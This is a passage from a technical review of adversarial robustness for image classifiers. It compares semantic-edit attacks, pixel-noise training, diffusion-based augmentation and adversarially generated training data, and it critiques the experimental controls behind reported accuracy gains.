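SIA has mixed effects on accuracy on unattacked photographs. Fine-tuning an eyeglasses classifier on attacked photographs lowered its accuracy from 99.63% to 99.52%. But when Luo and colleagues trained new classifiers on photographs of which only 1% showed the attribute, the attacked images raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 90.2% to 94.3% for eyeglasses and from 62.7% to 70.1% for bangs. Also giving the rare class more weight raised accuracy for bangs to 79.4%, whereas extra weight alone reached only 63.4%. The attacked images helped considerably less when the classifiers started from pretrained weights, because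 those weights already encoded useful features from more balanced data.

### When the search also changes pixels

In 2023, Luo and colleagues compared SIA with PGD and SPT as sources of training images. SPT, a 2019 attack by Joshi and colleagues, changes only AttGAN's attributes. For each method, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the eyeglasses classifier on the same number of attacked photographs. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under several attacks, with the pixel limit in brackets.

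| Attack | No further training | PGD training | SPT training | SIA training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step (1.5/255) | 73.97% | 86.55% | 77.76% | 94.01% |
| PGD (1.5/255) | 50.63% | 81.98% | 16.52% | 86.90% |
| SIA (1.5/255) | 12.59% | 27.90% | 74.01% | 67.07% |
| One-step (4/255) | 22.47% | 22.09% | 41.78% | 45.51% |
| SIA (4/255) | 4.56% | 10.85% | 10.55% | 12.57% |

The SIA-trained classifier resisted PGD attacks better than the PGD-trained classifier did. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that SIA's robustness transfers to other attacks while PGD's does not. However, SIA also searches over pixels, so its classifier had already been trained on this kind of change. The PGD classifier was also trained for only one pass through a fixed set of images. Standard PGD training, which generates new attacks for every batch, might have outperformed SIA training.

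SPT is a more direct test of whether training on attribute edits protects against pixel noise. It made the classifier less robust, with accuracy under PGD falling from 50.63% to 16.52%. AttGAN's redrawing of the images can't be the only cause, because SIA also trains on redrawn images. The main differences are that SPT doesn't perturb the pixels directly and changes the attributes much more. Under the one-step attack, the SPT classifier appears slightly more robust than the original, so testing with that attack alone would have missed the damage.

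SPT training also beat SIA training against the SIA attack, by 74.01% to 67.07%. SPT's larger edits may better prepare a classifier for attribute changes, which account for most of the SIA attack's effect. SIA training performs better overall because it does well against both PGD and SIA, but it is not the best defence against attribute changes.

None of the classifiers resists the larger SIA attack, which has a pixel limit of 4/255. Even the classifier trained on SIA, with a limit of 1.5/255, gets only 12.57% of images right, so its protection does not extend far beyond the attack strength used in training.

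The SIA figures also vary between experiments. In an earlier comparison of attacks, SIA fooled the original eyeglasses classifier on 68% of images at 1.5/255, so the classifier got about 32% right, compared with 12.59% here. The two experiments used different photographs, but their one-step and PGD results agree to within two percentage points, so the photographs are unlikely to explain the gap. A change in SIA's settings may explain it.

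Luo and colleagues also measured how evenly the classifier's sensitivity spreads across attributes. The standard deviation of the sensitivities fell from 0.115 before further training to 0.092 with PGD, 0.085 with SPT and 0.078 with SIA, which they interpret as less bias. But these sensitivities only measure how far the search moved each attribute, so a more even spread could mean that the classifier no longer relies on one attribute, or just that the search now has to move all of them.

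### Pixel-noise defences against larger edits

Training on attribute edits does not protect against pixel noise, and the reverse also seems to be true. In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained a face-recognition network with seven-step PGD at a limit of 8/255. The network then recognised 86.7% of unaltered faces, 46.7% of faces under a 20-step PGD attack and 10% under their own attack, which edits features such as hair colour.

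These percentages come from very few images. The network had to distinguish only ten people, and the test set was a tenth of their photographs. The percentages fit a test set of 30 photographs, in which case the network identified the right person in 14 under PGD and in three under SemanticAdv. A difference this large is probably real, but the exact percentages are imprecise.

It is also unclear how far the edits themselves caused the errors. SemanticAdv uses StarGAN, a face editor, to make a version of the face with one attribute changed, such as blond hair instead of black. It then mixes the internal features $F$ of the original face with the features $F'$ of the edited one:

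$$F^{*} = \beta \odot F + (1-\beta)\odot F'$$

SemanticAdv chooses a separate mixing weight in $\beta$ for every element of the features. Qiu and colleagues compared it with a simpler version that uses a single weight for the whole attribute. Against one face-recognition network, the simpler version succeeded on 0.08% of images and the full attack on 100%. Complete edits without any mixing also almost never worked. This means that blond hair alone rarely fools the network, but an attack that can freely combine thousands of small features does. SemanticAdv is therefore partly a structured form of noise.

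A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee only covers changes up to a certain size. Poursaeed and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and reports the most common answer. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies gets that answer, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

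$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

With $\sigma=0.5$, the value used in the test, and 99% agreement among the copies, the guaranteed distance $R$ is $0.5\times2.33$, or about 1.16. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and brightening each of them by a tenth of the range moves the image a distance of 38.8, more than 30 times $R$. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even a modest change of lighting.

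The smoothed classifier got 63.1% of unaltered images right. Its accuracy fell to 37.8% when GAT changed StyleGAN's noise variables and to 21.7% when GAT changed the style. The 800 attacked images showed only cars and cats, and the classifier was already fairly inaccurate. Still, the style edits reduced its accuracy by about two-thirds without violating the guarantee.

### Norm-bounded training in 2025 and 2026

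The comparisons date from 2019 to 2023, and norm-bounded training has improved considerably since then. Diffusion models have helped a great deal, mainly by generating extra training images that are then perturbed with PGD.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use what happens inside the diffusion model. For each training image, they add a little noise to the unaltered version, run it through a frozen diffusion model and record the internal representation $h$. The classifier meanwhile receives the attacked version $\hat x$. A small trainable network $g$ converts the classifier's own representation $r(\hat x)$ into a form comparable with $h$, and training minimises

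$$L_{\text{attack}} - \lambda\cos\big(g(r(\hat x)),\, h\big)$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ is the usual loss on attacked images, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term (1.2 in the experiments). The loss falls as the two representations become more alike, so the classifier learns to process an attacked image much as the diffusion model processes the original. The diffusion model isn't needed after training.

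The table shows how generated images and this alignment affect accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each pair lists clean accuracy first, then accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Generated images | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.62% / 55.27% | 89.18% / 57.71% |
| 1 million | 91.12% / 63.35% | 92.32% / 64.09% |
| 20 million | 92.44% / 67.31% | 93.17% / 67.86% |
| 50 million | 94.35% / 71.31% | 95.13% / 72.03% |

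The network also changes between some rows, so the generated images account for only part of the improvement from top to bottom. Alignment adds 2.4 points of robust accuracy without generated images and less than one point with them. Robust accuracy is still slightly below the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024 with six times as many generated images.

The gain from alignment seems to depend on the diffusion model being trained to remove noise. When Huang and colleagues replaced that model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, which is lower than without alignment.

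A diffusion model's representations are not robust enough to replace adversarial training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers (2025)* describes a method that takes less compute than adversarial training. It leaves the diffusion model unchanged and trains a small classifier on its internal features. Huang and colleagues found that much of the apparent robustness of such classifiers comes from the random noise they add at test time. Accuracy dropped substantially when the attack accounted for this randomness.

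Adversarial training now lowers clean accuracy by much less than the eight points that Mądry and colleagues found in 2017. The best network in the table reaches 95.13%, about as much as theirs did with ordinary training. But it had a newer design and 50 million extra training images, and it might score higher still without attacks in its training.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that some of the remaining loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. They looked at images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after pixel changes of only a tenth of the usual limit. Using weaker attacks on these images during training hardly affected robustness, and clean accuracy improved when the attack strength was suitable. Full-strength attacks were essential for all other images. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong attacks on the borderline images give the network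 no learnable pattern and only make the boundary between classes more complicated.

On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, Huang and colleagues reached 76.3% clean accuracy and 56.4% against AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization (2026)* examined 21 ImageNet models trained on pixel noise and concluded that this kind of robustness is not enough to make a model group images as people do.

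### Several attacks at once

Even among pixel attacks, training against one norm does not fully protect a classifier against the others. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes to an image. At a typical CIFAR-10 limit of 12, an attacker can turn 12 colour values from zero to full brightness. An $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255 can change all 3,072 values, for a total of about 96, but each by at most about 3%. A classifier trained only against these small, widespread changes may not resist a few large ones.

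*Auto-ART (2026)* tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, against attacks under several norms. Their average accuracy over the norms was 12.3 points lower than under $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, and their accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. The $\ell_1$ attacks did the most damage to models trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise.

Researchers now often report union accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right under every attack considered. *S2O (2026)* points out that union accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under the most damaging attack. It is usually lower, because different attacks succeed on different images. For example, a classifier that withstands each of three attacks on 70% of images has a union accuracy of 34% if the failures are independent.

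Accuracy against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together is still modest. *Robust CurveMoE (2026)* combines several networks and chooses between them for each image. It reached 18.23% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it reached 39.65%, with a clean accuracy of 73.58%.

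A classifier can also fail when the attack is of a familiar kind but a different strength. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels (2026)* trains one model for a whole range of limits by drawing the limit at random for each image. With $N$ limits above zero, an image stays unaltered with probability

$$p = \frac{M}{M+N}$$

and otherwise gets one of the $N$ limits with equal probability. If there are eight limits and $M$ is 2, a fifth of the images stay unaltered and a tenth get each limit. A larger $M$ favours clean accuracy. The same idea could help SIA, whose classifier did well at 1.5/255 and failed at 4/255.

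Unforeseen robustness is resistance to attacks that the defender did not anticipate. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training (2025)* describes a defence in which developers keep fine-tuning the model as new attacks appear. It builds on a finding by Croce and Hein that a model which resists both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks also resists attacks in the norms between them, so developers do not need to train on every norm. This shortcut depends on the geometry of norms, and nobody has a comparable rule for realistic edits, such as one showing that resistance to changes in hair and lighting implies resistance to changes in pose.

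### Training on noise and edits together

Neither kind of training covers the other's attacks, so an obvious remedy is to combine them, as SIA does. *StyleAT (2026)* applies this combination to face recognition. Part of its training searches a generator's latent code for harmful edits, and an optional part adds pixel noise. The experiments measure resistance to DiffPrivate and BoundStyle, two attacks that alter faces with a generator.

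Adding pixel noise to the training raised accuracy against strong DiffPrivate attacks by up to 9.3 points but barely changed it against BoundStyle (−1.2 to +0.9 points). An older form of adversarial training that doesn't search through a generator raised accuracy by 12.9 points against one strength of DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle.

*StyleAT* concludes that training on pixel noise handles imperceptible changes, while large, smooth edits require a search through the latent code. The results also show that "realistic edit" is too broad a category for robustness claims. Both attacks use a generator to change a face, but the same defence helped against one and hurt against the other. A classifier that resists StyleGAN edits may therefore still fail on edits from a diffusion model, even when both change the same attribute.

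## Accuracy on real images, and what the adversarial search adds

A classifier that resists edited images is of limited use if it becomes worse at ordinary photographs. Counterfactual training often preserves accuracy on real images, and both GAT and ZOOM raised it slightly. But those comparisons used a baseline classifier trained without generated images, so the gain could come from the adversarial search or just from having more images.

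Separating the effect of the adversarial search from that of the generated images requires a control classifier, trained on randomly chosen images from the same generator with the same labels and number of training steps. If it does equally well, the search wasted computation. A strict control would also use the computing time saved by skipping the search to train on more random images, but very few experiments do this.

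### AdvMix against random mixing

Gowal and colleagues built a control of this kind for AdvMix. The control, random mixing, keeps the coarse layers of a photograph's StyleGAN code and replaces the fine layers with those of a random code, without any gradient steps. They trained a small network on CelebA in several ways and measured its accuracy on unaltered test photographs. As before, they named only one of the four labels.

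| Training | Label 1 | Smiling | Label 3 | Label 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.49% | 90.22% | 83.52% | 78.05% |
| PGD, limit 4/255 | 95.34% | 91.11% | 81.43% | 76.61% |
| PGD, limit 8/255 | 95.22% | 89.29% | 79.46% | 74.39% |
| Random mixing | 96.70% | 90.36% | 84.49% | 76.41% |
| AdvMix | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% |

On the smiling label, random mixing made almost no difference, while AdvMix removed about a fifth of the errors. On average across the four labels, random mixing lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and AdvMix raised it by 1.7. Gowal and colleagues suspect that CelebA's training and test photographs differ slightly in finer style. AdvMix searches for difficult styles, whereas random mixing produces them only by chance.

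The random-mixing control doesn't show whether the gradient steps matter or whether picking the hardest image is enough. AdvMix tries up to five random styles per photograph and refines each with gradient steps, while random mixing uses a single style. Training a classifier on the hardest of five random styles, without gradient steps, would help answer this. The results also include no measure of how much they vary between training runs. The images were only 64 pixels wide, and Poursaeed and colleagues object that gains at this resolution may not carry over to larger images.

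Mild PGD training, which uses no generator, also raised the smile detector's accuracy, to 91.11%, a gain more than two-fifths as large as AdvMix's. It lowered accuracy on the other three labels by one to two points. The smile result is an exception to Gowal and colleagues' statement that PGD training consistently reduces clean accuracy.

### Rare colours

The coloured-digit test shows more clearly when the adversarial search is worth using. Every digit was red, green or blue, the test digits had random colours, and the classifier was linear. Gowal and colleagues varied how many of the digits used to train the generator were red.

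| Generator's training digits | Random mixing | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced colours | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

Write $q_c$ for the share of colour $c$ among the generator's images and $L_c$ for the classifier's loss on a digit in that colour. For each digit, the two methods try to lower

$$\text{random mixing: } \sum_c q_c L_c \qquad\qquad \text{AdvMix: } \max_c L_c$$

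With a balanced generator, each $q_c$ is one third, as in the test, so random mixing trains for the same average that the test measures. AdvMix concentrates on the worst colour for each digit, and a linear classifier may have to give up some accuracy on the other colours to do better on that one. Gowal and colleagues explain AdvMix's lower score differently, saying that adversarial training can be unstable.

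When 99.9% of the digits are red, the first formula gives green and blue a combined weight of only 0.001. Over five passes through 60,000 training digits, random mixing would produce about 300 green or blue digits. The second formula doesn't contain $q_c$, so AdvMix's accuracy hardly changes as long as the gradient leads the search to the rare colours.

By a rough calculation, searching finds examples with less compute than random generation only when fewer than one random image in 100 exposes the failure. AdvMix takes up to 35 gradient steps per image, and each step takes about three times as much compute as generating an image, so one search takes about as much compute as generating 100 random images. The generator with 99% red digits is almost exactly at this threshold, and there AdvMix leads by less than two points.

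Rare variations also matter less if the classifier can learn about them from common ones. Gowal and colleagues repeated the test with a convolutional network and ten mixed colours, using a generator trained mostly on zeros and therefore mostly on one colour. Random mixing still reached 97.63% accuracy, against 98.79% for AdvMix. They explain that random mixing did well because each colour contains some red, green and blue.

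### Adversarial prompts for animals and birds

Yeo and colleagues tested their adversarial prompts on photographs from two wildlife camera sites that were not in the training data. They used two classifiers, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), and also trained each classifier on images from a search against the other. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Source of the generated images | ResNet50 | ViT |
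|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts naming the animal | 72.94% | 73.07% |
| Guided search against the ResNet50 | 83.97% | 72.61% |
| Guided search against the ViT | 83.87% | 77.21% |

Part of the ResNet50's 11-point gain comes from the guidance, which used unlabelled photographs from the test sites and so made the generated images look more like the test images. The plain prompts used no information from these photographs. The guided search also beat prompts that a language model wrote from captions of the photographs, but the language model had only text to work from, while the guided search compared images directly. A cleaner control would keep the image guidance and drop only the attack.

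The unguided search is better evidence that attacking the classifier helps, because it used no information about the test sites. With only 556 generated images, it beat the language model's prompts and did about as well as the guided search, although its snowy pictures didn't look like the test sites.

It is less clear that the search has to target the classifier that will train on the images. The ResNet50 did as well with images found against the ViT as with images found against itself, but the ViT gained nothing from images found against the ResNet50. Yeo and colleagues conclude that images found against one model can still help another considerably, but only the ResNet50 result supports this. Perhaps the ViT already classified most of the images that fooled the ResNet50 correctly, while the images that fooled the ViT were hard for both models.

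On Waterbirds, the guided search did best when there were few images. The unguided search fell behind a plain prompt as the number of images grew. The language model's prompts put both kinds of bird in the same scenes, so some images showed waterbirds on water, which the training set already contained. The guided search found separate prompts for each kind of bird, so it produced fewer of these redundant images.

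That advantage is real, but it took a lot of computation. The search ran 1,000 gradient steps for each of eight prompts, generating images at every step, to produce at most 839 training images. If half of all random scenes are useful, doubling the number of random images supplies as many useful ones as a perfect search, and generating another 839 random images would have taken far less computation. The form of guidance also made a large difference, with accuracy at 84.0% when the target was a text description and 77.3% when it was a set of example photographs.

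### Random words as a control in depth estimation

The depth experiments include a much closer control, in which Yeo and colleagues gave the made-up words random embeddings instead of searching for them. The table gives the error of their first depth network after fine-tuning (lower is better). Common corruptions include blur, noise and fog. The 3D corruptions account for the shape of the room, so fog, for example, thickens with distance. Replica is a separate collection of rooms.

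| Images used for fine-tuning | Unaltered | Common corruptions | 3D corruptions | Replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 2.35 | 4.93 | 4.79 | 5.38 |
| Plain prompt "room" | 2.47 | 5.03 | 4.17 | 5.30 |
| Random made-up words | 2.38 | 4.96 | 4.11 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial prompts | 2.49 | 4.36 | 4.02 | 5.12 |
| Adversarial prompts, starting from a noisy photograph | 2.59 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 4.96 |
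| Style augmentation | 2.42 | 4.15 | 3.85 | 5.16 |

Random-word prompts achieved almost 90% of the improvement that adversarial prompts did on 3D corruptions, and nearly all of it on Replica. On common corruptions, random-word prompts didn't help, while adversarial prompts cut the error by 12%. The search therefore helped most where random-word prompts failed to expose the model's weakness. But it also raised the error on unaltered photographs by 6%, or by 10% in the version that starts from a noisy photograph.

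Style augmentation gives the training photographs the visual style of other pictures, without a search or a diffusion model. It did about as well as the adversarial prompts and reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs less. For the second depth network, it did clearly better on common corruptions, with an error of 2.80 against 3.35 for the best adversarial prompts. So adversarial prompts work better than random prompts with the same generator, but the much simpler style augmentation made the search for them unnecessary here.

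Yeo and colleagues also ran a cleaner control that the wildlife test lacked. They guided image generation towards blur or fog without the adversarial attack. With enough generated images, adding the attack lowered the error further, though not for every kind of corruption.

### SIA and rare classes

Luo and colleagues tested SIA on imbalanced training sets in which only 300 of 30,000 photographs showed the attribute. Adding attacked images raised accuracy by about four points for eyeglasses and seven for bangs, but the test had no control without the adversarial search.

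The improvement came from missing fewer of the faces with bangs. The ordinary classifier found 26% of them. Training on attacked images raised this to 41%, and also giving the rare class more weight in the loss raised it to 60%. Two standard augmentations did worse than no augmentation. One of them, CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, produced a classifier that never detected bangs.

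Randomly chosen AttGAN edits might have done as well as the attacked ones. AttGAN was trained on all of CelebA, including its labels for bangs and eyeglasses, so its edits added information that the 300 examples could not provide. Luo and colleagues also don't specify which photographs they attacked. About 15% of CelebA faces have bangs, so if the 30,000 attacked photographs came from the full collection, they would add roughly 4,500 faces with bangs to the original 300, which alone could explain the gain.

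With pretrained classifiers, accuracy for eyeglasses rose only from 97.93% to 98.48%. AutoAugment, a standard method that applies learned combinations of simple edits, reached 98.42%. Accuracy for bangs fell from 92.50% to 90.31% unless the rare class had extra weight, in which case it rose to 93.04%.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues gave a mathematical example in which robustness and accuracy conflict. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and many weak features, which are individually poor clues but together almost settle the answer. An attacker who can change every feature slightly can make the weak ones point to the wrong class, but can't reverse the strong one. If a classifier has clean accuracy $1-\delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most

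$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier that classifies 99% of clean inputs correctly can classify at most 19% of attacked inputs correctly. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate on both, so it is more robust but four points less accurate on clean inputs.

The same reasoning applies beyond pixel noise, whenever an attacker can reverse evidence that is useful on ordinary inputs, such as the grass behind a cow. Realistic edits avoid this conflict between accuracy and robustness only if the attribute they change carries little real evidence, or if the classifier had learned to rely on it too much. The fine style of a portrait is weak evidence of whether the person is smiling, which fits AdvMix's gain on that label. Gowal and colleagues reasonably conclude that accuracy is "not necessarily at odds with robustness", but it may be for other tasks and edits,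 as the rise in depth error on unaltered rooms suggests.

Training on generated images can also lower accuracy on real ones, as it did when Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on images from Song and colleagues' attack, which uses an older GAN. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell from 99.5% to 98.2%, more than tripling the number of errors, while accuracy on the attack's images rose from 12.8% to 84.5%.

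To support their view that poor images had lowered accuracy, Poursaeed and colleagues compared an image classifier's internal responses to generated faces and real photographs. Faces from the older attack clustered apart from the photographs, while GAT's mixed with them. Their view is plausible, but they were testing a rival method and did not use random images from the older GAN as a control. Those images might also have lowered accuracy, in which case the generator would be at fault rather than the search.

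### Targeted and untargeted images since 2025

The best recent controlled comparison tests deliberate practice, the loop that steers a diffusion model towards images the classifier is uncertain about. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues ran it with and without steering on 100 ImageNet classes, keeping the diffusion model, the final number of images and the 50,000 training steps the same. Accuracy on real photographs was 68.0% with steering and 61.6% without. The gap was almost the same, 69.3% against 63.1%, on a much larger set of real photographs not used for tuning.

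Without steering, adding images during training gave nearly the same accuracy as generating them all in advance, so the gain comes from which images the model makes rather than from adding them gradually. A weaker and a stronger steering setting each lowered accuracy by more than a point.

Their figures also allow a comparison at equal generation time. One run used 256,000 images, 64,000 ordinary and 192,000 steered. A steered image takes 1.82 times as long to make as an ordinary one, so the whole set took as long as about 413,000 ordinary images would have. The table compares it with fixed sets of ordinary images.

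| Training images | Generating cost, in ordinary images | Photographs | Sketches | Art and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256,000, mostly steered | 413,000 | 65.5% | 43.4% | 67.3% |
| 400,000 ordinary | 400,000 | 61.9% | 36.0% | 59.8% |
| 4 million ordinary | 4,000,000 | 62.3% | 36.4% | 60.9% |

Here random generation does not match steered generation even with ten times the budget. The advantage of steering is about twice as large on sketches and artworks as on photographs. However, these classifiers trained without any real photographs, which might provide some of the same benefit as the steered images.

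Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, kept the real photographs and found a way to choose which images to generate that takes less compute. Their method, TADA, trains a classifier for a few epochs, divides the training images into two clusters by the classifier's outputs, and picks the cluster with the higher average loss. A diffusion model then makes variations of only those photographs by adding noise to each one and removing it. The classifier is used to select the photographs, but no gradient passes through the generator.

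On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying the chosen 30% to 40% of photographs gave a lower test error than varying an equal number at random. It also gave a lower error than varying all of them, in well under half the generating time. On a collection of flower photographs, editing every image with another generator raised the error from 8.55% to 8.92%, while editing only the chosen ones lowered it to 8.08%. Choosing the right photographs may therefore bring some of the benefit of a search with much less computation, though Nguyen and colleagues did not compare TADA with a gradient search.

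They also found that picking photographs by cluster worked better than picking them by loss or by misclassification, which is a reason not to always choose the image with the highest loss, as an adversarial search does. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that removing hard examples partway through training on CIFAR-10 improved accuracy, and that the benefit was larger in PGD training than in ordinary training. It attributes this to networks memorising such examples instead of learning from them. An image can be hard because it shows a rare variation that the classifier could learn, or because its label is doubtful, and the loss alone doesn't distinguish the two.

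Untargeted images, by contrast, are too easy to classify. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) tested several generators on images of physical injuries. None consistently beat AugMix, which mixes simple distortions of real images. Classifiers trained on real images also recognised the generated injuries more often than real ones, with recall 11% to 45% higher depending on the generator. The researchers had hand-picked about 50 good examples from each generator, which probably made those images even easier to recognise.

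*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) argues that a model that already handles 95% of cases learns nothing from most random images. It proposes a planned experiment instead of a gradient search. Testing every combination of $k$ two-valued factors, such as day or night, requires $2^k$ images, while a fractional design needs $2^{k-p}$. For ten factors and $p=6$, that means 16 images instead of 1,024. The smaller design relies on factors acting mostly separately, so it could miss a failure that needs a particular combination of all ten. Training on images that target the weaknesses found this way far outperformed training with no synthetic images, but that comparison lacks the relevant control, training on an equal number of random synthetic images.

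Randomly generated images have helped most in norm-bounded training, which still searches for adversarial pixel noise to add to them. In 2021, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, added such images to CIFAR-10 and raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by nine points, to 66.1%. Even very blurry images, sampled from a simple statistical model of each class, raised it by almost a point.

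The 2021 work also gives three conditions under which random images are enough for a classifier with unlimited capacity:

- The classifier that labels the generated images is accurate on realistic ones.
- The generator almost never produces an image that is adversarial to that classifier.
- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

The generator with 99.9% red digits shows how much the assumption of unlimited capacity and computation matters. Green and blue digits had some chance of appearing, but too few appeared to train a small classifier in five passes through the data. Under the second condition, an existing classifier can label random images automatically, which is a practical advantage. A search against that same classifier deliberately violates the condition, so its images need labels from another source.
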